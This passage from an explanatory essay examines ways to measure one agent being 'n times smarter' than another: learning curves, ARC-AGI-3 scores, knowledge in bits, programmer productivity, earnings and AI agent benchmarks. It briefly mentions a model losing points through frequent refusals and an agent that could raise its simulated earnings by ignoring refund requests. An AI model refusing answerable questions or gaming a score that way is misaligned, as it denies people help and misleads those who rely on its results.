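Lee and colleagues found a statistical problem by refitting the model to 26 of the 27 datasets. Some students had made five attempts at a skill and others more than 300. When the researchers kept only the first ten attempts, the spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. Learning curves flatten with practice, so a line through 300 attempts is less steep than one through the first ten. Many programs also let students move on once they have mastered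 a skill, so fast learners have shorter records than students who struggle.

A wider spread doesn't automatically mean a larger multiplier, because the average rate rose as well. In nine datasets, Lee and colleagues fitted short and long practice records separately. If rates follow a normal curve, as the model assumes, their results imply the following ratios between a student at the 75th percentile and one at the 25th:

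| Course | Records of more than ten attempts | Ten or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| High school geometry | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Middle school geometry | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| College language course | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Primary school fractions | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| College computer science, tutoring program | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| College computer science, online course | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The ratio is higher for short records in three courses and lower in three others. In the remaining three datasets, the model estimates a negative learning rate for students at the 25th percentile in one of the groups, as if practice made them worse, so the ratio is meaningless. The choice of records can therefore change the multiplier by a factor of three in either direction. Lee and colleagues claim only that this kind of data can't show whether students learn at very different rates. The replication with MATHia can't show this either, since it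 used the same model on the same kind of records.

### Learning a game without instructions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of learning efficiency for AI. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation said it hoped its next test would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. That test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small computer games without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels.

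The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, measures learning by the number of actions a player needs to finish a level on first contact. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the reference agent is roughly the median person among those who finished the level. If that person needs h actions and the AI needs a, the AI scores

(h / a)².

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An AI that beats the person gets slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last level counts for a third of the total and the first for a fifteenth. The final score is the average over all games and can't exceed 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking time doesn't affect the score, so an AI can reason for an hour before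 each move without losing points. The score therefore separates learning from working speed more cleanly than most tests do.

At launch, the best AI model scored half a percent. Eight months later, another scored 100%.

| 2026 | Model | Score, standard set-up | Score, reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% | |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | |
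| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the November score of 100%, and Mowshowitz reports the other two November scores.

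The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software around the model also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for GPT-5.6. It seems fair to count memory as part of learning, since a person who forgot every train of thought after each move would learn slowly too. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, instead treats the effect as a reason to discount the result. Most of the improvement since July also appears in the standard set-up.

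These percentages are not multipliers, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI learned 200 times faster in November than in March. An AI scores 25% if it finishes every level with twice as many actions as the reference person, or if it matches the person in a quarter of the games and fails in the rest. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the person. Any level it finishes therefore earns at least 4%, and the tiny scores of March mean that models rarely got past the early levels.

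The score can't distinguish between large multipliers because it is capped at 100%. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so its multiplier is above one, but an AI that learned 1,000 times as efficiently would get the same 100%. Even without the cap, counting actions would understate differences in learning, because each level takes a minimum number of moves however well the player knows the rules. Suppose a level takes at least 20 moves, and a person wastes ten more finding out the rules. If an AI wastes only one, it finishes in 21. The person used ten times as many moves to learn the rules, but only 1.4 times as many in total. An AI that guessed the rules at once would be infinitely better by wasted moves and 1.5 times better by total moves.

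### Prior knowledge looks like fast learning

Suppose two English speakers take up Italian, and one has already spent 600 hours learning Spanish. That person reaches a conversational level in 200 hours, while the other needs 600. The Spanish speaker learns three times as fast if only the Italian lessons count, but takes longer, 800 hours, if the time spent on Spanish is included. The two learners may well have the same talent for languages.

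Chollet therefore accounts for priors as well as experience. Since nobody can measure all of an agent's priors, his paper recommends comparing only agents that start with similar ones, and using tasks that require only what people seem to be born with: a sense of objects, of goals, of small numbers and of simple geometry. ARC-AGI-3 follows this advice and contains no letters, arrows or pictures of real things. But a test can't control what else the test-taker already knows. The paper says that AI systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, which rules out every large language model and, strictly speaking, anyone who grew up with video games.

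The foundation has evidence that prior knowledge affected its older tests. Those tests use coloured grids, which models receive as grids of numbers. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one, it correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned colours. Its training data probably included many such puzzles. The foundation keeps most ARC-AGI-3 games secret, so models can't have memorised those, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. The score alone doesn't show how much of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from better learning and how much from practice.

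The people who build the software around a model can also supply knowledge. With a set-up that researchers had designed with a few public games in mind, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the secret ones, by having existing models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 in the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a freely available model and no internet connection. Nobody trained it on the test games, and it recorded confirmed and rejected hypotheses in files as it played. The system learned during play, but its designers had already worked out how to learn such a game.

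One way to remove the confound is to train a model from scratch. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small neural network on about 1,000 puzzles from the foundation's oldest test, using one graphics card for an hour and a half. The network saw no text or other data, so its whole experience is known, and it solved 44% of the puzzles. Most people can solve most of them after seeing a few examples of each. But people have spent years looking at objects before they see their first puzzle, so the comparison now underestimates the machine.

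### Children and language models

The choice of starting point matters most when we compare people with language models. GPT-6 Astra learns an unfamiliar game faster than the typical person if we count from the first move, but language models look like extremely slow learners if we count from the start of training. A child hears up to about 100 million words by the age of 13. Leading American companies rarely publish the size of their training data, but in 2025 China's Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which is roughly 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child hears.

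The figure of 270,000 doesn't meet Chollet's condition that both learners must reach the same level. Qwen3 can write in more than a hundred languages and answer questions about tax law, which few 13-year-olds can do. Much of its data went into this wider knowledge rather than into learning to speak. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, allows a fairer comparison by limiting models to 100 million words. Its organisers reported that the best entries did better on their language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. So a model needs far less than 270,000 times a child's data to learn basic grammar and comprehension. But the entries went over the same text many times, which reduces the data needed but takes more computing power, so they would look less impressive on a measure such as effective compute.

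Counting words also leaves out most of what a child takes in. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has received about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. A child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, so the total is 115 terabytes. At about four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 144 terabytes. That is 1.25 times as much data as the child received, compared with 270,000 times when counting words. But most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment earlier, and blind children also learn to talk, so a large part of those 115 terabytes can't be necessary for language.

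## Knowing n times as much

We can count what people and AI systems know rather than what they take in. If A knows 40,000 words and B knows 20,000, A knows twice as many. Knowing no words is a true zero and the unit is one word, so the ratio is meaningful.

Much of what looks like intelligence is knowledge. A doctor who identifies a rare disease at a glance has usually read about it or seen a case before, and a cleverer doctor who has done neither may never work it out. Knowledge also accumulates over a lifetime and across people, so this measure is easy to apply to groups. If two people know 20,000 facts each, together they know between 20,000 and 40,000, depending on how many they share. Two Bs with no facts in common could match an A who knows 40,000, but a thousand identical copies of B would still know only 20,000.

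### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

In the 1940s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two kinds. Crystallised intelligence consists of knowledge and practised skills, such as vocabulary and arithmetic. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a series. Cattell thought that people build up crystallised intelligence by using fluid intelligence to learn. That would explain why people who do well on tests of one usually do well on tests of the other, and why vocabulary predicts a person's total IQ score well.

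Scores on fluid tests start to fall in early adulthood, while vocabulary keeps growing. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, estimate that an average American knows 42,000 words at 20 and learns another 6,000 by 60, which makes the older person's vocabulary 1.14 times as large. In *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words*, 18-year-olds knew about 56% of the words and 75-year-olds almost 70%, or 1.25 times as many. A multiplier based on knowledge would therefore put the 75-year-olds ahead, but they would probably have done worse at finding the next shape in a series, so one based on fluid intelligence, if it existed, would put them behind.

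### Testing a sample

Nobody has time to test a person on a whole dictionary, so testers pick words at random and scale up. Suppose a dictionary has 60,000 entries and the tester picks 200 for each person. A knows 140 of them, or 70%, and B knows 70, or 35%. The estimates are 42,000 words for A and 21,000 for B. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × N,

where p is the share known, n the size of the sample and N the size of the dictionary. That gives about 3,800 words either way for A and 4,000 for B. The multiplier is 2, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to 2.5. With 800 words each, the range narrows to between 1.8 and 2.2.

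The size of the dictionary cancels out when we divide A's estimate by B's, but which words it contains still matters. Both people probably know nearly every word in a children's dictionary, so their ratio there is close to 1. A chemist might know fifty times as many chemical terms as a lawyer. People also claim to know words they don't, so testers often mix in made-up ones. If somebody claims to know 70% of the real words and 10% of the made-up ones, a common correction is to subtract the 10% and record 60%.

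The number of words a person knows depends on what counts as a word and what counts as knowing it. Brysbaert and colleagues' figure of 42,000 is for lemmas, so "walk" and "walked" count as one word. These lemmas belong to only 11,100 word families, which also group "help" with "helpful" and "helpless". The top 5% of 20-year-olds know about 52,000 lemmas and the bottom 5% about 27,000, a ratio of 1.9. Knowing a word here can mean only knowing that it exists. *Assessing the size of non-Māori-speakers' active Māori lexicon* distinguishes recognising a word from the harder task of choosing its meaning from several options and the still harder task of defining it.

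Some kinds of knowledge have no convenient list to sample from. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*) borrowed a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. They asked language models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems and checked the answers against reference sites. A model probably has few theorems left to name if nearly every one has come up many times, and more left if many have come up only once.

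| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Total including lemmas, laws, formulas and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,703 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 2,410 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 2,640 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,645 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 2,481 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 293 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but its estimated total is lower. The larger Llama model knows 1.28 times as many theorems as the smaller one, but almost exactly the same number when lemmas, laws and formulas are included. The last two rows imply that Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, knows six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, which is hard to believe. The method can only count what a model brings up, so a model that keeps repeating the same famous theorems will seem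 to know few. Asking about specific theorems would avoid this, but would require a list of them.

### How much a person remembers

Counting facts gives a person's sex and passport number equal weight, although the passport number is much harder to remember. Information theory measures facts in bits. The answer to a yes-no question holds one bit when both answers are equally likely. A fact that picks out one of k equally likely possibilities holds log₂ k bits, so a day of the week holds 2.8 bits and a nine-digit passport number about 30.

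The psychologist Thomas Landauer used bits in 1986 to estimate how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, they took tests, such as multiple-choice questions, that were sensitive enough to pick up vague memories. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, converted the difference into bits and divided it by the study time. For example, if someone studies a passage for ten seconds and can then answer 20 yes-no questions that others can only guess at, they have remembered 20 bits, or two per second of study.

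People remembered close to two bits per second for every kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that rate would add up to about three billion bits. Landauer's estimates were all on the order of a billion bits, or roughly 100 megabytes. Merkle considers this figure accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it excludes skills such as riding a bicycle.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a similar estimate of how much an adult knows about English. They measured knowledge by how much learning reduced a learner's uncertainty.

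| Knowledge of | Best guess, in bits |
|---|---|
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 |
| The sounds that make up each word | 400,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Individual speech sounds | 750 |
| Sentence structure | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, around 1% of Landauer's estimate for all memory. Some of the rows come from data. To measure knowledge of word frequency, the researchers asked 251 people which of two words was more common. They were right 77% of the time, about as often as if they sorted all words into four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word. The largest number relies more on assumptions, namely that people know 40,000 words and that each meaning has a position along 300 dimensions, at one bit per dimension. Other reasonable assumptions put the total between 0.8 million and 41 million bits, so this method could only distinguish two people whose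 knowledge of English differed enormously.

### How much a language model can store

A language model stores its knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To measure how much they can hold, researchers train models on synthetic data whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The birth date has 67,200 possible values, so it holds 16 bits. The whole biography holds about 47, not counting the name. Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, and models that had seen it 100 times stored one. At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English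 Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn and so can only be memorized. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 options, so it held 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions make it possible to compress a string to 104 bits, the model must have stored the other 600. As the researchers added strings, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter.

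More recent measurements are lower. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random links between invented entities without error. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the experiment with random data on another family of models.

| Source | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
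| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random links, larger sets | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random data | 0.8 |

The results depend on how long training lasts, how well the researchers tune it and which parameters they count. In the largest model that Basareh and colleagues needed, 99% of the parameters were in a table with one row per entity. Leaving that table out of the count would raise the figure from 2.2 bits per parameter to about 150.

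These experiments measure how much a model can store, not how much commercial models know. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions about facts that can't be deduced, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Among 93 models of known size, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Any other model's score can therefore be converted into the number of parameters a typical open model would need to match it.

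GPT-5.5 answered 83% correctly, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 62%, which corresponds to 236 billion. GPT-5.5 knows 1.3 times as much by correct answers and 20 times as much by equivalent size. Each size estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Refusing to answer also counts as not knowing. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals, since the newer model probably hasn't forgotten most of what the older one knew.

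### Comparing a model with a person

At two bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store two trillion bits, 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person. But this compares the model's capacity with what a person has actually retained. Comparing capacities may reverse the result. Merkle cites estimates of 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses in the brain. At one bit each, the geometric mean of that range gives 100 trillion bits, 50 times the model's capacity. Merkle distrusts such counts because the brain is highly redundant and many synapses may not add to memory.

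It would be fairer to compare what the person and the model actually store, but nobody knows how many bits a commercial model contains. Its training data are much messier than invented biographies, and when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts useless text with one part useful text, their models stored up to 20 times less of the useful part. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the room for arbitrary facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, partly because more structured knowledge takes up the space. If that room were a hundredth of a bit per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would hold ten times as much as a person instead of 2,000 times.

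We could also give the person and the model the same test, but the result would depend on which questions we chose. Few people could answer many of Li's 1,400 questions. If the questions were about the person's own street, family and job, the person could answer nearly all of them and the model almost none. A random sample of all facts would avoid this problem, but there is no list of all facts to draw it from.

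Even a reliable ratio would not show that the model is smarter by the same factor. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters, so at two bits per parameter it could store more than 1,000 times Landauer's estimate, yet it solved fewer than 60% of a set of primary-school maths problems. If storage measured intelligence, PaLM would already have reached Alexandr Wang's "1000x", and an ordinary one-terabyte disk, which holds eight trillion bits, would exceed it.

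### What counts as one fact

Someone who knows that Anna is taller than Ben and that Ben is taller than Carl can work out that Anna is taller than Carl, so it is unclear whether they know two facts or three. The problem gets worse with general rules. If a child has memorised 1,000 sums, we can count 1,000 facts about addition, but a child who can add knows either one rule or infinitely many facts.

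Counting bits solves part of this problem, because a fact that follows from others adds none. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, each person's employer determines their place of work, so that sixth fact adds zero bits. Basareh and colleagues found that models use such patterns. A smaller model was enough when every link also held in reverse, as with siblings, or when some links followed from others, as a parent's mother must be a grandmother.

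But counting stored bits can penalise understanding. A short program for addition takes fewer bits than a list of 1,000 sums with their answers, so a child who can add may be rated as knowing less than one who has memorised the list. Morris and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on real text. Once there was more text than a model had room for, it memorised less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones. They therefore separate memorisation from generalisation, and their figure of 3.6 bits covers only memorisation.

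Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful a fact is. A patient's passport number is 30 bits and whether they are allergic to penicillin is at most one, but the doctor needs to know about the allergy. An English speaker who forgot all sentence structure could no longer tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", yet by Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate they would lose less than 0.01% of their knowledge of English, measured in bits.

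The philosophy paper *Knowing More About Questions* (Habgood-Coote, 2022) proposes to measure how much a person knows about a question by counting the possible answers they can rule out. Suppose there are 12 suspects in a murder. If A has ruled out ten and B five, A knows twice as much about who did it. Measured in bits, the ratio is 3.3, because A has gained 2.6 bits by narrowing 12 possibilities to two, and B has gained 0.8 by narrowing them to seven. If the question is who did it and with which of six weapons, there are 72 possible answers. Suppose B knows the weapon and A knows nothing about it. A can then rule out 60 answers and B 65, so B knows more. The proposal gives a clear count for each question, but a multiplier for knowledge in general would also require a way to choose and weight the questions.

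### Ranking agents by ordinal numbers

Counting facts doesn't work for an agent that knows everything that follows from what it knows, because even one axiom has infinitely many consequences. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) considers such agents sitting in an empty room and stating truths forever. They believe nothing false, and a computer could in principle list everything they know. Alexander ranks them with ordinal numbers, which continue past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the smallest infinite ordinal, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, which is ω + ω.

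Computer programs can represent these numbers. Each program represents the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints. A program that stops without printing anything therefore represents 0, a program that prints that program represents 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 represents 2. A slightly more complex program prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, so it represents ω. A program that prints the ω program represents ω + 1.

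An agent's level is the smallest ordinal above all those whose programs it recognises as belonging to this system. An agent that recognises a program for every finite number, but none for ω, is at level ω. One that also recognises a program for ω, but for nothing higher, is at level ω + 1. Alexander conjectures that each step beyond all the earlier methods requires strictly greater intelligence, because the agent has to spot a pattern and generalise it.

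Alexander prefers ordinals to real numbers because real numbers rule out a case that ought to be left open, in which a master agent designs an endless series of agents, each much more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If intelligence were a real number and each improvement added at least one point, the series would eventually overtake the master. With ordinals, the series can climb through 1, 2, 3 and so on forever while the master stays at ω, which is greater than every finite number.

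Alexander also proves that if A knows B's program and knows that B states only truths, A ranks above B. Alexander takes this as a reason to doubt that AI systems will design ever more intelligent successors, since a designer presumably knows its creation's program. But the theorem doesn't apply if the designer knows the program but can't prove that everything the new system states is true.

The measure can't be used on real people or AI systems, because they make mistakes and have limited time. Alexander compares it to IQ because it puts all agents in a single order, even though one may be better at some things and another at others. It also gives "n times smarter" no meaning. An agent at level ω + 1 is smarter than one at level ω, but no whole number multiplies ω to give ω + 1, since ω·1 is ω and ω·2 is already ω + ω, and ordinals have no fractions. No finite multiple of 5 reaches ω either.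 Even doubling is ambiguous, because two copies of ω in a row make ω·2, while ω copies of 2 in a row make only ω. Alexander claims only that a higher ordinal means more intelligence.

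## Earning or producing n times as much

Multiples are easier to interpret for money than for ordinal numbers, because money has a true zero and a fixed unit. If A earns $100,000 a year and B earns $50,000, A earns twice as much, and two people on B's salary together earn what A does. The same goes for output, such as the number of cars a worker sells or patients a doctor treats.

Earnings also reflect more abilities than a test of speed or vocabulary can. A good lawyer needs knowledge, judgement and social skill, and clients decide how much each counts when they choose whom to pay, so psychologists don't have to. Clients pay for results that are useful to them, so being good at puzzles earns nothing unless it helps produce those results.

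### The 10x programmer

The best-known multiplier of this kind is the "10x programmer", who supposedly gets ten times as much done as others. It goes back to an experiment with a different purpose. In 1968, Sackman, Erikson and Grant, in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, compared programmers who worked directly at a computer with programmers who handed in their work and waited two hours for the results. Twelve professionals, with seven years' experience on average, each wrote one program to solve algebraic equations and another to find the way through a maze. They then debugged one program online and the other offline until it passed a standard set of tests. Debugging was faster online, but the differences between people were much larger:

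| | Highest | Lowest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours debugging, algebra | 170 | 6 | 28 |
| Hours debugging, maze | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| Hours coding, algebra | 111 | 7 | 16 |
| Hours coding, maze | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| Program length in instructions, algebra | 6,137 | 1,050 | 6 |
| Program length in instructions, maze | 3,287 | 651 | 5 |

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, showed that the famous ratio of 28 is too high. It mixes people who debugged online with people who had to wait for each result, and within either group the largest ratio is 14. Three of the twelve people also wrote in low-level assembly language, and two of those three took the longest. Without the three, the ratio is 9.5. Construx's *Origins of 10X* defends the tenfold claim by arguing that a large gap remains after allowing for the flaws.

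But 9.5 is the ratio of the slowest person's time to the fastest person's, and that ratio grows with the size of the group. Suppose the programmer at the 75th percentile of working time takes twice as long as the one at the 25th, and the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve. The slowest of 12 such programmers will typically take about 5 times as long as the fastest, and the slowest of 1,000 will typically take about 28 times as long.

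Prechelt therefore compared the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half. Across 61 tasks and 614 people, the ratio was usually about 2. Some of the faster people probably saved time by doing worse work, since everyone kept working until the program was correct in only a few of the experiments. The ratio also depends heavily on which people are compared. In a single dataset of Java programmers in Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), the slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the ratio is 3.7 between the 90th percentile and the median, and 2.55 between the 75th and the 25th.

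The large ratios also come mostly from very slow people rather than very fast ones. Sackman and colleagues wrote that one poor performer could use up as much time as 5, 10 or 20 good ones. A later analysis by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball* summarises, found that much of the variation comes from a few poor performers and from the same person having good and bad days. Yet the institute's article, reposted as Nexus Decode's *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), describes the old ratios of 10 to 28 as comparing top performers with average ones. The 1968 experiment compared the fastest programmer with the slowest in the group. A programmer who is ten times as fast as the slowest of twelve may be only two or three times as fast as the average.

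### Simple and complex jobs

Output varies more in jobs that require more thought. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, estimated the standard deviation of workers' output as a percentage of the average. If output follows a normal curve, their estimates imply these multipliers:

| Complexity of the job | Standard deviation | 75th percentile compared with 25th | 99th percentile compared with average |
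|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 32% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| High | 48% | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The 2.0 for complex jobs is close to Prechelt's figure for programmers. Someone who produced ten times the average in such a job would be almost 19 standard deviations above it, which would be practically impossible if output followed a normal curve. Real output can be more lopsided than a normal curve, and Hunter and colleagues found considerably larger differences in sales jobs.

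Intelligence explains only part of the difference in output. Common estimates of the correlation between test scores and job performance range from about 0.3 to 0.5. If the average worker in a complex job had an IQ of 100, a colleague with an IQ of 130 would then produce 1.3 to 1.5 times as much on average.

Scientific research may have larger gaps. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem, solving it, noticing that the solution matters and writing it up. If output is the product of eight such abilities, someone who is 50% better at each produces 1.5⁸, or about 26 times as much. Combining many abilities is therefore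 also a drawback of output as a measure, because the ratio can be far larger than the difference in any single ability. AI Impacts also doubts that general ability explains most of these gaps, since they could come from learning or from skills that have little to do with intelligence.

### IQ and income

Earnings are a poor measure of intelligence among high earners, at least in Sweden. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a test taken for compulsory military service. Average scores rose clearly with wages, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Men on €120,000 earned twice as much as men on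 €60,000, but on average did no better on the test. The study, as quoted in Fortune (2023), found no evidence that people with extraordinary wages were "more deserving than those who earn only half those wages".

The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, whose earnings were also measured between the ages of 35 and 45. The Finnish curve closely resembles the Swedish one for the bottom 90% of earners. In the top 10%, where the Swedish curve flattens, the Finnish one gets steeper. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then added Norway, with more than 350,000 men from each country. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than median earners, and almost none of the top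 1% had very low scores.

Terviö could not explain the difference. The two countries may distinguish wages from capital income differently, which would matter most for the rich. Some future top earners in Sweden may also not have tried very hard on the test. The Finnish and Norwegian samples are much larger, so relying on the plateau would be unwise.

Even in Finland, though, you can't tell much about one person's ability from his earnings. Among men at the 10th percentile of earnings, one who outscores three quarters of the others on the test would score slightly above the median for men at the 80th percentile of earnings. Pay can also change without a change in ability. Böhm found that wages in the Swedish financial sector rose extraordinarily over several decades, with no sign that workers there had become more talented, on average or at the top.

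### A 1% edge and a hundredfold prize

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in income. In his superstar markets, customers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and a performer can serve many more customers at little extra cost.

Suppose pianist A plays 1% better than pianist B, by a standard that all listeners share. Without recordings, each plays to a full hall of 500 people a night, and if listeners pay in proportion to quality, A earns 1.01 times as much as B. Now suppose each releases a recording for $10. A million buyers compare the two and choose A's, while another 10,000 buy B's because their shop stocks only that one. A takes in $10 million and B takes in $100,000, so A earns 100 times as much as B while playing only 1% better.

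If A played 50% better, the ratio would still be 100, because the same people would buy the same recordings. If the shop also stocked A's recording, B would sell nothing and the ratio would be infinite. So the earnings ratio depends on how many customers can reach the better performer, and hardly at all on how much better they are. Counting how many Bs it would take to match A's income doesn't help either. A hundred Bs would not match it, because each listener wants only one recording and would still choose A's.

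The argument about pianists may also apply to chief executives, since a good decision is worth more in a larger company. *CEOs and the economics of superstars*, a 2022 talk from the Nobel Symposium on Inequality, presents a model in which the most able managers run the largest firms. In the model, fitted to the 500 largest American companies in 2004, the best chief executive earns more than six times as much as the 250th best, but would raise the value of a given company by only about 0.02% more. For the 250th largest company, worth $25 billion, that difference is $5 million.

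The model's estimates of talent are based on pay and company size, because nobody can observe a manager's talent directly. They also depend on the assumption that companies compete freely for the best managers. In a rival theory mentioned in the talk, executives use their influence over the board to raise their own pay. If that theory is right, the sixfold difference may not reflect any difference in ability.

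### AI agents on paid work

AI agents don't draw wages, so researchers give them either a simulated business to run or work that people have already been paid to do. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test of the first kind, by Andon Labs. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, haggles with suppliers who may try to cheat it and handles refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, though no person actually earned this in the test. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000, roughly an eighth of that estimate.

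Even with money, the multiple depends on whether we compare final balances or profits. Each agent starts with $500. If A finishes with $1,000 and B with $600, A has 1.7 times as much money but has made five times as much profit. If B finishes with $400, the ratio of profits is meaningless because B made a loss. An agent could also finish richer by ignoring every refund request, but few people would call that smarter.

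The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on real projects that professionals were paid to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well. When the index launched in 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, The Decoder reported scores of 16.1% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

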